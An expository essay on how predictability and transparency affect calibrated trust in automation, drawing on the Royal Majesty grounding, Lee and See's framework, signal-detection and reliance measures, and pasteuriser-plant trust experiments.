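# How predictability and transparency affect the calibration of trust in automation

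## Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts an automated system and what that system can do. In this literature, automation means technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process, such as an autopilot or an AI assistant that recommends a treatment. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have written about calibration since the 1980s. Calibration matters in practice because people both follow automation when it is wrong and reject it when it is right.

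*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that set much of the field's vocabulary, opens with cases of both. The better-known one is the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which left Bermuda for Boston on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people aboard. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came apart about 52 minutes after departure. Without satellite data, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and compass heading without accounting for wind or current. The receiver chirped for one second and showed two small codes, "SOL" and "DR", on a screen in the chart room. The display on the main console did not change. Wind and sea pushed the ship steadily west, and the following night it ran onto a shoal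 near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. Lee and See say the ship drifted for 24 hours, but the NTSB report says the error went undetected for more than 34.

The officers plotted their position on a chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver. The autopilot also had an alarm, set to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was dead reckoning too, both positions came from the same compass and speed inputs, so they agreed even though both were wrong. A separate radio receiver, the Loran-C, was working and showed the correct position at the grounding site, but the second officer regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed. That evening the lookouts reported red lights where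 there should have been none, and later blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged the reports and took no action. He also told the master that he had seen a buoy he had not seen, because the GPS showed the ship on its track. The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on the automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training and poor design. Its investigators thought the crew may have come to believe that a second source of position was unnecessary because the GPS had been reliable for 3½ years.

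Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* describes the opposite case. Some paper-mill operators in her field studies rejected automated controllers and so undermined the controllers' potential benefit. Merle Rubin's July 1988 review of the book in The Christian Science Monitor, *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, describes pulp-mill workers who depended on a machine they did not trust. Others relied on the computer so completely that they could not recognise a real problem on the floor unless it appeared on their screens. Rejection and over-reliance both occurred in the same kind of workplace. The workers who depended on a machine they distrusted show why researchers need separate terms for what people feel about a system and what they do with it.

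### Attitude and behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A traveller who expects her phone alarm to wake her for an early flight trusts it in this sense. She has a goal, she cannot be sure the alarm will wake her, and she will be asleep when it is due to ring. Reliance is the behaviour of using the system or following its advice. The traveller relies on the alarm if she goes to bed without asking the hotel for a wake-up call.

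Earlier researchers had defined trust variously as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the state of being at risk. Lee and See organise these definitions with a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Factors such as workload, perceived risk, the effort of switching the system on and a lack of time can affect whether trust leads to reliance. Self-confidence also matters a good deal. In process-control experiments that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1994, operators leaned towards manual control when they had high confidence in themselves and low trust in the automation, and towards the automatic controller when their self-confidence was low. Inferring trust from reliance alone can therefore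 lead to mistakes. A traveller may trust her alarm and still book a wake-up call because missing her flight would be expensive, or she may distrust the alarm and use it anyway because the hotel has no night staff.

Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is rejecting it when it would help. Following a satnav down a road that closed last month is misuse, and taking the battery out of a smoke detector because it goes off whenever someone makes toast is disuse. The terms come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They explained that designers produce so many false alarms because they set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose that a fault is present in 1 case out of 1,000, and that an alarm catches every fault and sounds wrongly in only 1% of the healthy cases. Over 1,000 cases it will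 sound about 11 times, and about 10 of those alarms will be false. Although the alarm is right in 99% of cases, an operator who has learned to ignore it has correctly learned that it is usually false when it sounds.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is how closely a person's trust in automation matches what the automation can do. Suppose a weather app is right about rain four days out of five. A user who expects it to be right that often has well-calibrated trust. If she expects it never to fail, she overtrusts it. If she takes an umbrella every day because she thinks such apps are always wrong, she trusts it too little, which Lee and See call distrust.

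*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of highly automated driving, describes calibrated trust as trust that corresponds exactly to the system's capabilities, and treats the absence of both misuse and disuse as its reflection. This is fine as an ideal, but the absence of misuse and disuse is not a reliable test of calibrated trust, because reliance also depends on the other factors listed above. For example, a tired operator may let a system run despite accurately judging it to be unreliable.

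A person's trust can be right on average but wrong in most particular cases, so Lee and See use two properties besides calibration to describe good trust. One is resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A person who trusts tomorrow's forecast only slightly more than the forecast for ten days ahead has poor resolution, because a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust.

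Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. With functional specificity, trust differs between parts of a system, so a driver might trust her car's cruise control but not its automatic parking. People seem able to make such distinctions. In process-control studies from 1992 and 1996 that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. With temporal specificity, trust changes from moment to moment as conditions change, so a driver might trust lane-keeping on a clear road but stop trusting it when snow covers the markings.

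Lee and See connect temporal specificity to a first-order differential equation, which describes fairly well how trust changes after a fault. Trust closes a fixed share of the remaining gap in each unit of time, so the fault's effect is largest immediately and then fades exponentially. In Lee and Moray's 1994 work, a time-series model of this kind accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. The time constant measures how quickly trust catches up with the system's present condition. If it is long compared with how fast the system's capability changes, trust will always reflect the system's past capability. In the extreme case of the Royal Majesty, the crew's trust matched the GPS receiver's performance over the previous 3½ years very well but did not change at all when the cable came loose.

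### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See describe three kinds of information that people use to decide how far to trust a system. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are now using it as they intended.

All three apply to the Royal Majesty. The crew had ample evidence about performance, which was excellent, but knew much less about process. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, says that nobody on watch, with the possible exception of the navigator, appeared fully proficient with the navigation system, and cites the officers' lack of knowledge of the receiver's dead-reckoning mode. The ship's owner had not bought the classroom and simulator training that the autopilot's manufacturer offered.

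Purpose is the least obvious of the three. Engineers at Raytheon designed the GPS receiver in the mid to late 1980s as a stand-alone device. The satellite network was incomplete and navigators commonly used dead reckoning, so it made sense for the receiver to fall back to dead reckoning automatically. The receiver flagged its data as invalid when it did this. But the autopilot's designers, at a different company, did not expect a device that identified itself as a GPS to send anything except GPS positions, and they did not program the autopilot to read the flag. Each product suited the use its makers had in mind, but the combination on the Royal Majesty's bridge did not match what either company had intended.

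Predictability belongs primarily with performance, because an operator who can predict what a controller will do has watched it or heard about its record. Consistency also lets her make inferences about process, since a system that always treats similar cases alike probably follows a stable rule, which she can start to guess. Lee and See list predictability under performance in their text, but their summary table of earlier trust research puts one author's "predictability" under process, together with "consistency" and "openness". Both placements are reasonable, because people observe behaviour and infer mechanism from it. The inference can fail, because a run of good behaviour is compatible with more than one mechanism, including one with a fallback mode nobody has seen yet.

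Transparency lets an operator learn about a system's process and purpose more directly than by working them out from outputs. It covers information from or about the system that shows its state, reasons, expected results, confidence or limits. Automation took away one form of transparency in the pulp and paper industry. One of the operators Zuboff interviewed used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and said that other men went by smell. The computerised control room removed these cues, and he was uncomfortable without them. He had used them to judge the state of the process itself, whatever the controls indicated.

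Both kinds of evidence are also useful because, as Lee and See point out, an operator can observe some automation only by relying on it. For example, nobody sees how well a controller runs a pump until they hand the pump over to it. An operator who distrusts the controller leaves it off, so she collects no record of its performance and has no grounds for changing her mind. She can still gather evidence about its process and purpose while it is off, by studying how it works. Lee and See think that trust depends on whatever information is available, whereas in an older theory it grows in stages, from predictability to faith. A new user often has a description of the system's purpose before she has any experience of its behaviour.

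### Reliable, consistent, predictable, transparent

People use "reliable", "consistent" and "predictable" almost interchangeably when they praise a system, but a system can easily have some of these properties without the others. Reliability is the share of cases in which the system performs correctly. Consistency is behaving the same way in similar cases and over time, whether correctly or not. A clock that is always ten minutes slow is perfectly consistent but has no reliability, because it never shows the right time. It is also predictable to an owner who knows it is ten minutes slow, so she can still use it to catch trains.

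Predictability needs two definitions because users can feel sure of a prediction and be wrong. Actual predictability is how well users can predict the system's behaviour, which researchers measure by asking for predictions and scoring them. Perceived predictability is how well users feel able to predict it, which researchers measure with a questionnaire. For example, the owner of an inaccurate clock may know what it will show at noon, while her guest feels sure that he knows and is wrong. They might give the same answers on the questionnaire, even though only the owner can predict the clock correctly.

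Suppose a weather forecaster is right nine days out of ten and her misses follow no pattern. She is reliable, and a listener can calibrate his trust in her at about 90%. But he can't predict which days she will get wrong, so he has no basis for trusting her less on those days, and his trust lacks temporal specificity. For some purposes the slow clock is more useful, because its owner can foresee the error and correct for it.

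Neither consistency nor transparency guarantees predictability. A chess program at a fixed setting may play the same move every time it meets the same position, but a beginner still can't predict that move. A lottery machine with a clear plastic drum shows exactly how it works, but nobody can predict the numbers. A system can also be transparent when it has failed completely. A navigation screen that goes blank except for "no satellite signal" in large letters can't be used to find a position, but it shows its state clearly, which would have been a great improvement aboard the Royal Majesty.

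These distinctions lead to the testable claim that trust based on predictability and transparency should track capability better than trust based on novelty or expressive fluency. A cue can calibrate trust only if it changes when capability changes. A record of correct and incorrect outputs does change, as does an accurate display of the system's state. Expressive fluency, meaning smooth, confident or personable wording, need not change, because a developer can give the same wording to right and wrong answers. Lee and See cite 2001 work by Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee in which "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, and "Perhaps you should do this" to submissive ones. The fit between phrasing and personality affected acceptance there, and that fit is unrelated to the quality of the advice. Novelty may be slightly informative, since newer systems are often better,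 but it doesn't help a user decide which of a system's answers to doubt.

The same vocabulary now appears in research on AI agents. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, a recent conference paper, describes automation bias as deferring to a system's outputs even when contradictory evidence is available. This fits the second officer, who deferred to the system despite his lookouts' reports. His case is also the obvious difficulty for the claim, because his trust came from a long, steady record rather than from novelty or smooth wording. Steady records lead to complacency, in which people check automation less than its failures warrant. Past behaviour is evidence about a system only while the conditions behind that behaviour hold, and the main console showed no sign that they had changed. So predictability may need transparency about the system's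 current state before it helps with calibration. Transparency can also fail to improve calibration, as when an explanation raises people's trust in wrong outputs as much as in right ones.

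## How to measure whether trust is calibrated

If an explanation raised people's trust in right and wrong outputs by the same amount, it would look like a success in a study that measured only trust. To notice the problem, a tester has to know which outputs were wrong and check whether people trusted or followed those less than the others. The procedure is to measure how well the system performs on each type of case, record people's trust and reliance case by case, compare these with the system's performance, and repeat this when the system changes.

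### The procedure

Suppose a postal company wants to test a tool that reads addresses from photographs of parcels. A clerk can accept each reading or type in her own. The company first runs the tool on parcels whose addresses it already knows, and scores printed and handwritten labels separately. The tool might read 98% of printed labels correctly but only 60% of handwritten ones. If nine parcels in ten have printed labels, its overall reliability is about 94%, and a clerk who expects every reading to have a 94% chance of being right trusts the tool far too much on handwritten labels.

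The test set also needs enough errors. At 94% reliability, 100 parcels produce about six wrong readings, which is too few to tell a careful clerk from a lucky one. Adding more handwritten parcels solves this but makes the tool seem less reliable than it will be at work, so the clerk may learn to distrust it.

For each parcel, the tester then records the clerk's reading before she sees the tool's, the tool's reading, the clerk's final answer and how far she trusts the tool on that parcel. A single rating at the end of the session would not show whether she trusted the tool's readings of handwriting less. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey of 96 papers, cites one study in which ratings during the interaction reflected trust better than a rating at the end. The tester can also log how often the clerk checks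 the photograph, although how much checking is rational depends on how often the tool fails and how much time and effort a check takes.

Trust and performance are easiest to compare when they are in the same units. If the clerk expects the tool to read 95% of printed labels and 65% of handwritten ones, her expectations are close to the tool's actual accuracy for both types (good calibration), and she distinguishes well between them (good resolution).

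Updating the tool makes these results out of date, because people carry over expectations from the old version. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had seen an aid's reliability fall from 100% to 80% thought it less reliable than people for whom it had always been 80% reliable. When the aid's reliability rose, people's perception of it rose less than its actual performance.

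### What a trust questionnaire can show

Most trust questionnaires ask people how strongly they agree with a set of statements. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, used the Human-Computer Trust Scale, whose nine statements cover the system's competence, whether it acts in the user's interest, how risky it seems, and whether legal and technical safeguards support it. The answers can help a designer identify reasons for distrust that watching behaviour alone would not reveal. For example, two people may avoid a payment system equally often, one because she thinks it makes mistakes and the other because he doubts that the law would protect him.

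Beltrão and colleagues also tried to determine which scores indicate appropriate trust. In surveys between 2023 and 2025, 711 people watched a video about facial recognition in policing and 227 watched one about paying by face. They filled in the questionnaire and chose one of seven phrases to describe their trust, from complete distrust to complete trust. The researchers then matched ranges of scores to the phrases. They treated moderate-to-high trust as desirable and complete trust as a possible sign of overtrust, but they didn't measure how well either system worked. By this standard, moderate-to-high trust in a face-recognition system that is wrong half the time would count as desirable, while complete trust in a pocket calculator could count as overtrust. The researchers present the scale as a tool for initial evaluation, with scores to be interpreted in context, which seems the right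 way to use it.

A high trust score does not show that trust is calibrated, because it contains no information about the system's performance. Measuring performance as well only partly solves the problem because, as Wischnewski and colleagues point out, trust and capability are on different scales. Nobody can say whether a trust score of 4.2 out of 5 is too high for a system that is right 80% of the time. A tester can instead ask users to predict performance directly, for example how many of the next 20 handwritten labels a tool will read correctly, and compare their answers with the result. This measures only the part of trust that concerns performance. A questionnaire on perceived predictability has the same limitation as a trust score.

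Questionnaire answers do not predict behaviour very well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. Stated reliance therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in what people did.

### Right advice and wrong advice

The correct acceptance rate is the share of right advice that a person follows, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the person overrides.

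In a task with two possible answers, a user who rejects wrong advice gives the right answer. Suppose an aid for such a task is right in 80 of 100 cases. User A accepts all its advice and gets 80 right. User B knows that the aid is 80% reliable and accepts 80% of its advice, but picks the cases at random. On average, she accepts 64 of the 80 right answers and rejects 4 of the 20 wrong ones, so she gets only 68 right. User C accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and rejects 14 of the 20 wrong ones, so he gets 90 right.

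Average acceptance rates are not enough to measure calibration, because they don't show which advice people accept. User B's acceptance rate matches the aid's reliability exactly, yet she does worse than User A, who made no attempt to match it. User C accepts 82% of the advice overall, so a tester who compared only averages would think Users B and C relied on the aid in much the same way, and would miss a difference of 22 correct answers.

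Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well a person distinguishes right advice from wrong. It comes from signal detection theory, which researchers developed to study how well people pick out a signal from noise:

d′ = z(acceptance rate for right advice) − z(acceptance rate for wrong advice)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The z-score is 0 for 50%, about 1.64 for 95%, and about −0.52 for 30%. User C accepts 95% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, so her d′ is about 2.17. User B accepts 80% of each, so hers is 0. User A's d′ is undefined because the z-score of 100% is infinite, but she treats right and wrong advice identically, so she has shown no ability to tell them apart.

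A high d′ does not guarantee good decisions either. Someone who accepted half of the right advice and only 1.5% of the wrong advice would also have a d′ of about 2.17, but she would get only about 60 cases right. She tells right advice from wrong as well as User C does, but she is far too reluctant to accept advice that is usually right. Testers should therefore report both rates alongside d′, with the number of cases each is based on. User C's 70% rejection rate is based on only 20 wrong answers, so its 95% confidence interval is about 48% to 85%.

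Splitting the results this way can change what an experiment appears to show. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether natural-language explanations helped people rely on AI advice appropriately. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the advice came as a single recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it came in separate parts. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.515). The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice also did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. So the improvement doesn't show that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. If an aid is usually right, people can raise their total just by accepting more of its advice, which is how User A beats User B.

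### What the user would have answered alone

Another weakness of acceptance rates is that a person may agree with an aid without relying on it. Suppose User C answers every case before seeing the advice and gets 75 of the 100 right, including 60 of the 80 that the aid gets right and 15 of the 20 that it gets wrong. Then in 60 of her 76 correct acceptances, the aid only confirmed her own answer.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that need the person's own answer before the advice appears. Both use only the cases in which either the person or the aid is right at first, but not both:

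- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases in which the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of these in which she switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases in which the person's first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these in which she kept her answer.

In 20 cases, User C starts out wrong and the aid is right. She switches in 16 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 80%. In 15 cases, she starts out right and the aid is wrong. She keeps her answer in 14 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 93%. The table shows what happens if Users A and B begin with the same answers as User C.

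| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 100% | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 0% | 20% | 70% |
| Final answers right | 80 | 68 | 90 |
| d′ | undefined | 0 | 2.17 |
| Relative AI reliance | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | 0% | 20% | 93% |

Users B and C have the same relative AI reliance and differ only in relative self-reliance. A change to a system can also raise one measure while lowering the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with explanations based on features of the case (99% confidence interval). But they lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation (95% confidence interval). These comparisons use different control groups, so subtracting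 one from the other would not give a net effect. They do suggest that examples can make people more willing to accept the aid's advice, whether or not it is right.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) lists the eight possible combinations of a right or wrong first answer, right or wrong advice, and a right or wrong final answer. Schemmer and colleagues' measures cover only four of them. They leave out, for example, people who make the same mistake as the aid and then correct it, a case designers would surely want to know about. Asking people for an answer before showing them the advice may also make them think harder than they would if the advice were already on the screen, so the test could make them look more discerning than they will be when they use the finished product.

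### How studies have measured calibration

Most of the papers that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed in 2023 used a relative measure. Researchers gave participants systems that differed in reliability and checked whether participants trusted the more reliable ones more. But people can rank systems correctly and still overtrust some or all of them. For example, if people expect a 95% reliable aid to be right 95% of the time and a 50% reliable aid to be right 90% of the time, they rank the two correctly but overestimate the weaker one by 40 percentage points.

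Other researchers calculated how strongly trust correlates with reliability. Wischnewski and colleagues prefer this to the relative measure. However, they cite one of the teams that used it, which warned that a person whose trust changes dramatically with reliability may be overreacting.

Eighteen of the papers compared people's behaviour with an ideal. In a 2020 experiment by Jensen and colleagues, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in images, either checking each image themselves or delegating it to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate how many images a person should delegate at a given level of reliability. Delegating more than that, say 18, might count as overtrust, and delegating fewer, say 10, as undertrust. This method detects errors that a relative measure would miss, but it can mislead because people may delegate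 just to reduce their workload. It also doesn't measure whether people delegated the right images, so someone who chose at random, like User B, could score perfectly.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) covers 65 papers from 2012 to mid-2022. Nearly 40% of them measured appropriate trust with questionnaires, about 26% with behaviour and nearly 20% with both. The rest had no user study that measured it. The most common behavioural measure counted how often people agreed with right advice or disagreed with wrong advice. In a two-choice task, this equals the number of correct final answers, and User A would score 80% without examining any cases. Mehrotra and colleagues recommend using questionnaires and behaviour together, as do Wischnewski and colleagues, partly because the two can give different results.

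Newer studies more often measure reliance on right advice separately from reliance on wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis searched the literature up to December 2025 for experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found 22. Ten used relative AI reliance, and 20 collected people's own answers before showing the advice. But 20 tested novices, mostly laypeople or crowd workers, and 7 used a simulated AI. Wischnewski and colleagues had found no field studies among the 96 papers they reviewed. Good measures are available, but researchers have mostly applied them to people with little experience of the task and little at stake. A company designing a tool for experts would have to run its own tests.

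### Asking people to rate their own calibration

Asking people whether their trust is calibrated would be much easier. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea in May and June 2026. Each participant chose an AI system they had used and rated 24 statements on a five-point scale. Three statements measured what Rehman calls trust calibration, meaning people's own judgement that their trust matched the system's performance and that they could tell when to trust it. People who trusted their system more also rated themselves as better calibrated (standardised coefficient 0.631), and those who rated themselves as better calibrated reported relying on the system more (0.600).

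This design can show how people's perceptions are related. For example, trust was more strongly associated with how accurate people thought the system was (0.492) than with how well they felt they understood it (0.388). That could help a designer who wants to know what users' trust depends on, although a survey at a single point in time cannot show which perception causes which.

The survey cannot show whether anyone's trust was calibrated, because Rehman did not measure the systems' performance or record which ones people had chosen. He acknowledges this and suggests that people who trust a system may feel confident in their trust even when it is excessive. User A, who accepts everything, might rate her own calibration highly. The strong link between trust and self-rated calibration is not evidence of good calibration either, because more trust improves calibration only for people who trust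 too little and worsens it for people who trust too much. A researcher could test whether the self-ratings reflect actual calibration by giving the same people cases with known answers and comparing their ratings with their d′.

### When there is no answer key

Every measure in this section requires someone to know which advice was right. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that this makes calibrated trust too narrow a goal for many of the decisions in which people now use AI. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in a foggy trail as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, but that path has no trees to shelter under, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures his head. He was right to believe the tool about the distance, but he might have done better to wait, turn back or ask a more experienced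 hiker. A study of whether he trusted the tool appropriately would not cover those options.

Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known, from large-world problems, where they are not. They think calibration works well for small-world problems. In large-world problems, there may be no correct answer to compare the advice with, and the AI may change what the user wants during the conversation, which changes the standard for judging its advice.

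One reply is that researchers should give calibration a better formal basis rather than abandon it. Benk and Sokol cite 2024 work by Guo and colleagues, who use statistical decision theory to compare people's reliance with that of an ideal decision-maker. This approach accounts for how much each outcome matters, which a count of correct answers does not. Suppose that accepting wrong advice does 10 units of harm and rejecting right advice does 1. User A accepts 20 wrong answers, for a total of 200 units. User B accepts 16 wrong answers and rejects 16 right ones, for a total of 176. By this measure User B does better, although she gets 12 fewer cases right. Benk and Sokol respond that someone must first decide what the options are and how much each outcome is worth, which is the hard part of a large-world problem.

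The hiker seems a weaker example than they suggest. If his trust had good functional specificity, he would have trusted the tool about distance without assuming that the shorter path was also safer, and a tester could measure whether hikers make that distinction. The objection is stronger when nobody could write an answer key, as when someone asks an AI system whether to change career. A tester could score the factual parts of the reply, such as salaries and entry requirements, and measure whether people trust them appropriately. But she could not do even the first step of the procedure for the advice itself.

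## Whether consistent behaviour earns trust

A tester can check whether a system is consistent without an answer key by giving it the same case twice and comparing the results. Users notice consistency too, and according to an influential theory, their trust begins with it. Experiments show that people trust a machine less when its behaviour visibly varies, but the main ones did not find that trust starts with predictability. People can also keep trusting a machine that is always wrong in the same way.

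### A theory borrowed from close relationships

Rempel, Holmes and Zanna argued in 1985 that trust in close relationships rests first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. Suppose a woman notices that her new boyfriend always phones when he says he will, so she can predict what he will do. After a year she thinks of him as dependable, which is a judgement about his character as well as his phone calls. When they decide to move abroad together she needs faith, because nothing they have done so far shows how he will behave there.

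Muir applied this theory to machines in papers from 1987 and 1994. Jieun Lee's 2020 doctoral thesis at the University of Tsukuba, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, sets out Muir's definitions. Predictability is the perceived consistency of a machine's actions in a given situation. Dependability is how far an operator can count on the machine as a whole. Faith is the expectation that the machine will cope with future situations for which its past behaviour provides no evidence. Muir expected trust in an unfamiliar machine to develop in the same order as trust in a partner. If she was right, a designer who wants to earn trust should start by making the machine behave consistently.

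### The pasteurisation plant

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, tested the theory with a computer simulation of a milk pasteurisation plant. A pump moved milk from a vat to a heater. A valve then sent milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius to the output vat and returned cooler milk to the first vat. Hotter milk had burned and went to waste. Operators tried to pasteurise as much milk as possible. They controlled the heater by hand, but could set the pump's rate themselves or leave it to an automatic controller.

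The researchers gave the pump two kinds of fault. It might run at a different rate from the one requested, or its display might show a different rate from the real one. The pump's response and its display could each be accurate, wrong by a constant amount or wrong by a varying amount, which made nine versions of the plant.

Operators rated how well they could predict the pump's behaviour from moment to moment (predictability), how far they could count on it to do its job (dependability), how well it would cope with other states of the plant in future (faith), and how far they trusted it overall. Muir and Moray looked at which of the first three ratings best predicted overall trust as the operators gained experience. Faith mattered first and predictability last, the reverse of what Muir and Moray had expected.

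One plausible explanation is that new operators have to decide whether to use an automatic controller before they have seen much of it, so their early trust has to go beyond the evidence. But Jieun Lee's comparison of the experiments lists only six operators for the original experiment, all male engineering students, which is very few for establishing any order.

Muir and Moray also found that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and that any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even when it made no difference to the plant's overall performance.

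### The replications

Jieun Lee rebuilt the simulated plant and repeated the experiment with twelve male students, publishing the results with colleagues in 2021. After at least eight training sessions, each student ran all nine versions of the plant four times. Lee excluded the data from three students who crashed the simulation by failing to keep the right amount of milk in the main vat. Among the other nine, dependability was the best predictor of trust at all four points examined, from the first use of the automatic pump to a run of the fault-free plant after training. It accounted for 86% to 92% of the variation in trust, compared with 42% to 83% for predictability and 26% to 69% for faith.

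A second experiment in the thesis used twelve engineering students, six of them women, and excluded two for the same reason. Dependability was again the best predictor at three of the four points, but faith was the best at the end of training.

*Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) also reports two pasteuriser experiments, the second with engineering students. In both, dependability was the best early predictor of trust, and predictability and faith came later. This order matches neither the one Muir proposed nor the one she and Moray found. The thesis draws partly on this paper's analysis, so the two publications are not four independent replications.

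FORRT's online record of replications lists the 2021 experiment as a failure to replicate *Trust in automation. Part II*. That is fair for the order of the stages. Dependability did predict trust, but this result is less informative than it looks, because "To what extent can you count on the pump to do its job?" means almost the same as "To what extent do you trust the pump?" Answers to one would probably predict answers to the other whatever the operators' trust was based on.

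The weaker results for predictability don't show that consistent behaviour is unimportant, either, because the analysis compares operators with one another at a single point in time. If every operator had rated the pump as perfectly predictable, those ratings could not have explained why some trusted it more than others, even if all of their trust depended on its predictability. A better test is to vary the machine's consistency and measure how trust changes, which the researchers could do by comparing constant and varying faults.

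### Constant faults and varying faults

In Muir and Moray's original experiment, as Jieun Lee reports it, trust was highest when the pump had no error, lower when it had a constant error and lowest when its error varied. This was true of errors in both the pump's response and its display. Trust also tended to grow with practice when the pump responded accurately or had a constant error, but not when its error varied. This makes sense because an operator can allow for a constant error. For example, if the pump always delivers 10% more than requested, an operator who wants 20 litres a second can request about 18.2.

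The replications support this for the display but not for the pump's response. The table shows average overall trust (out of 100), calculated from the results for the nine versions of the plant in Jieun Lee's two experiments.

| Faulty function | Experiment | No error | Constant error | Varying error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | First | 83 | 79 | 75 |
| Display | Second | 84 | 80 | 75 |
| Response | First | 80 | 76 | 80 |
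| Response | Second | 81 | 76 | 81 |

In both experiments, operators trusted the pump significantly less when the display had a varying error than when it was accurate. Errors in the pump's response had no significant effect on overall trust in either experiment.

Constant and varying errors differed most clearly in how they affected the engineering students' trust in the display alone. The students rated that trust at 75 when the display was accurate, 73 when it had a constant error and 60 when its error varied. The varying display error also reduced their trust in the pump's response from 81 to 69, even though the pump worked properly. Muir and Moray had likewise found that distrust of one function of a component spread to another of its functions.

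These experiments don't show that a constant fault reduces trust less than a varying one of the same size, because the sizes were different. The constant response error was 10%, while the varying one was drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2%, so it was only about 1.6% away from the requested rate on average. The larger, constant error also lowered the operators' scores more. They averaged 90.8 with the constant error and 95.1 with the varying one in the first experiment, and 83.6 and 89.2 in the second. For a fair comparison, the varying error would need a standard deviation of about 12.5%, so that it also averaged 10%.

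A constant display error may also have reduced trust so little because some operators did not notice it. A gauge that always reads 10% too high looks normal, unlike one that jumps around. In the first replication, nine of the twelve students said they knew there were errors, but they could not say how the display errors differed from the response errors. The engineering students gave a display that was always wrong a rating of 73, only two points below their rating for an accurate one, which looks more like overtrust than trust earned through consistency.

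### How trust falls and recovers

In a 1992 experiment, John Lee and Neville Moray used a similar plant to study what happens to trust after a fault. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the experiment. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, each of which they could run automatically or by hand, for 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Participants rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

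Lee and Moray modelled trust on each trial as depending on trust in the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. In simplified form:

T(t) = a·T(t − 1) + b·P(t) − c·F(t)

Here T is trust, P is output, and F is 1 if there is a fault and 0 otherwise. The number a sets how much of the previous trial's trust carries over. If a is 0.7 and a single fault lowers trust by 10 points, 7 points of the loss remain after one trial and about 3.4 after three, if output is back to normal. This is a trial-by-trial version of the exponential recovery that Lee and See describe.

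In his doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), John Lee likewise found that the effects of both brief and continuing faults were spread over several trials. According to Jieun Lee's account of the 1992 experiment, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared but could partly recover even if the fault continued. The model suggests that trust recovers partly because operators who learn how a faulty pump behaves can allow for it, which improves output and, in turn, trust. Allowing for a fault would be harder if it changed from one trial to the next.

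Trust can also recover more fully. In Kraus and colleagues' 2019 driving study, as Jieun Lee summarises it, trust dipped right after the automation asked the driver to take over, then kept rising as the automation drove without errors.

Even when trust recovers, operators may not go back to the automatic controller, because their choice also depends on their confidence in working by hand. In his dissertation, John Lee reports that the choice also reflected persistent individual biases, which corresponded to people's general attitudes to automation.

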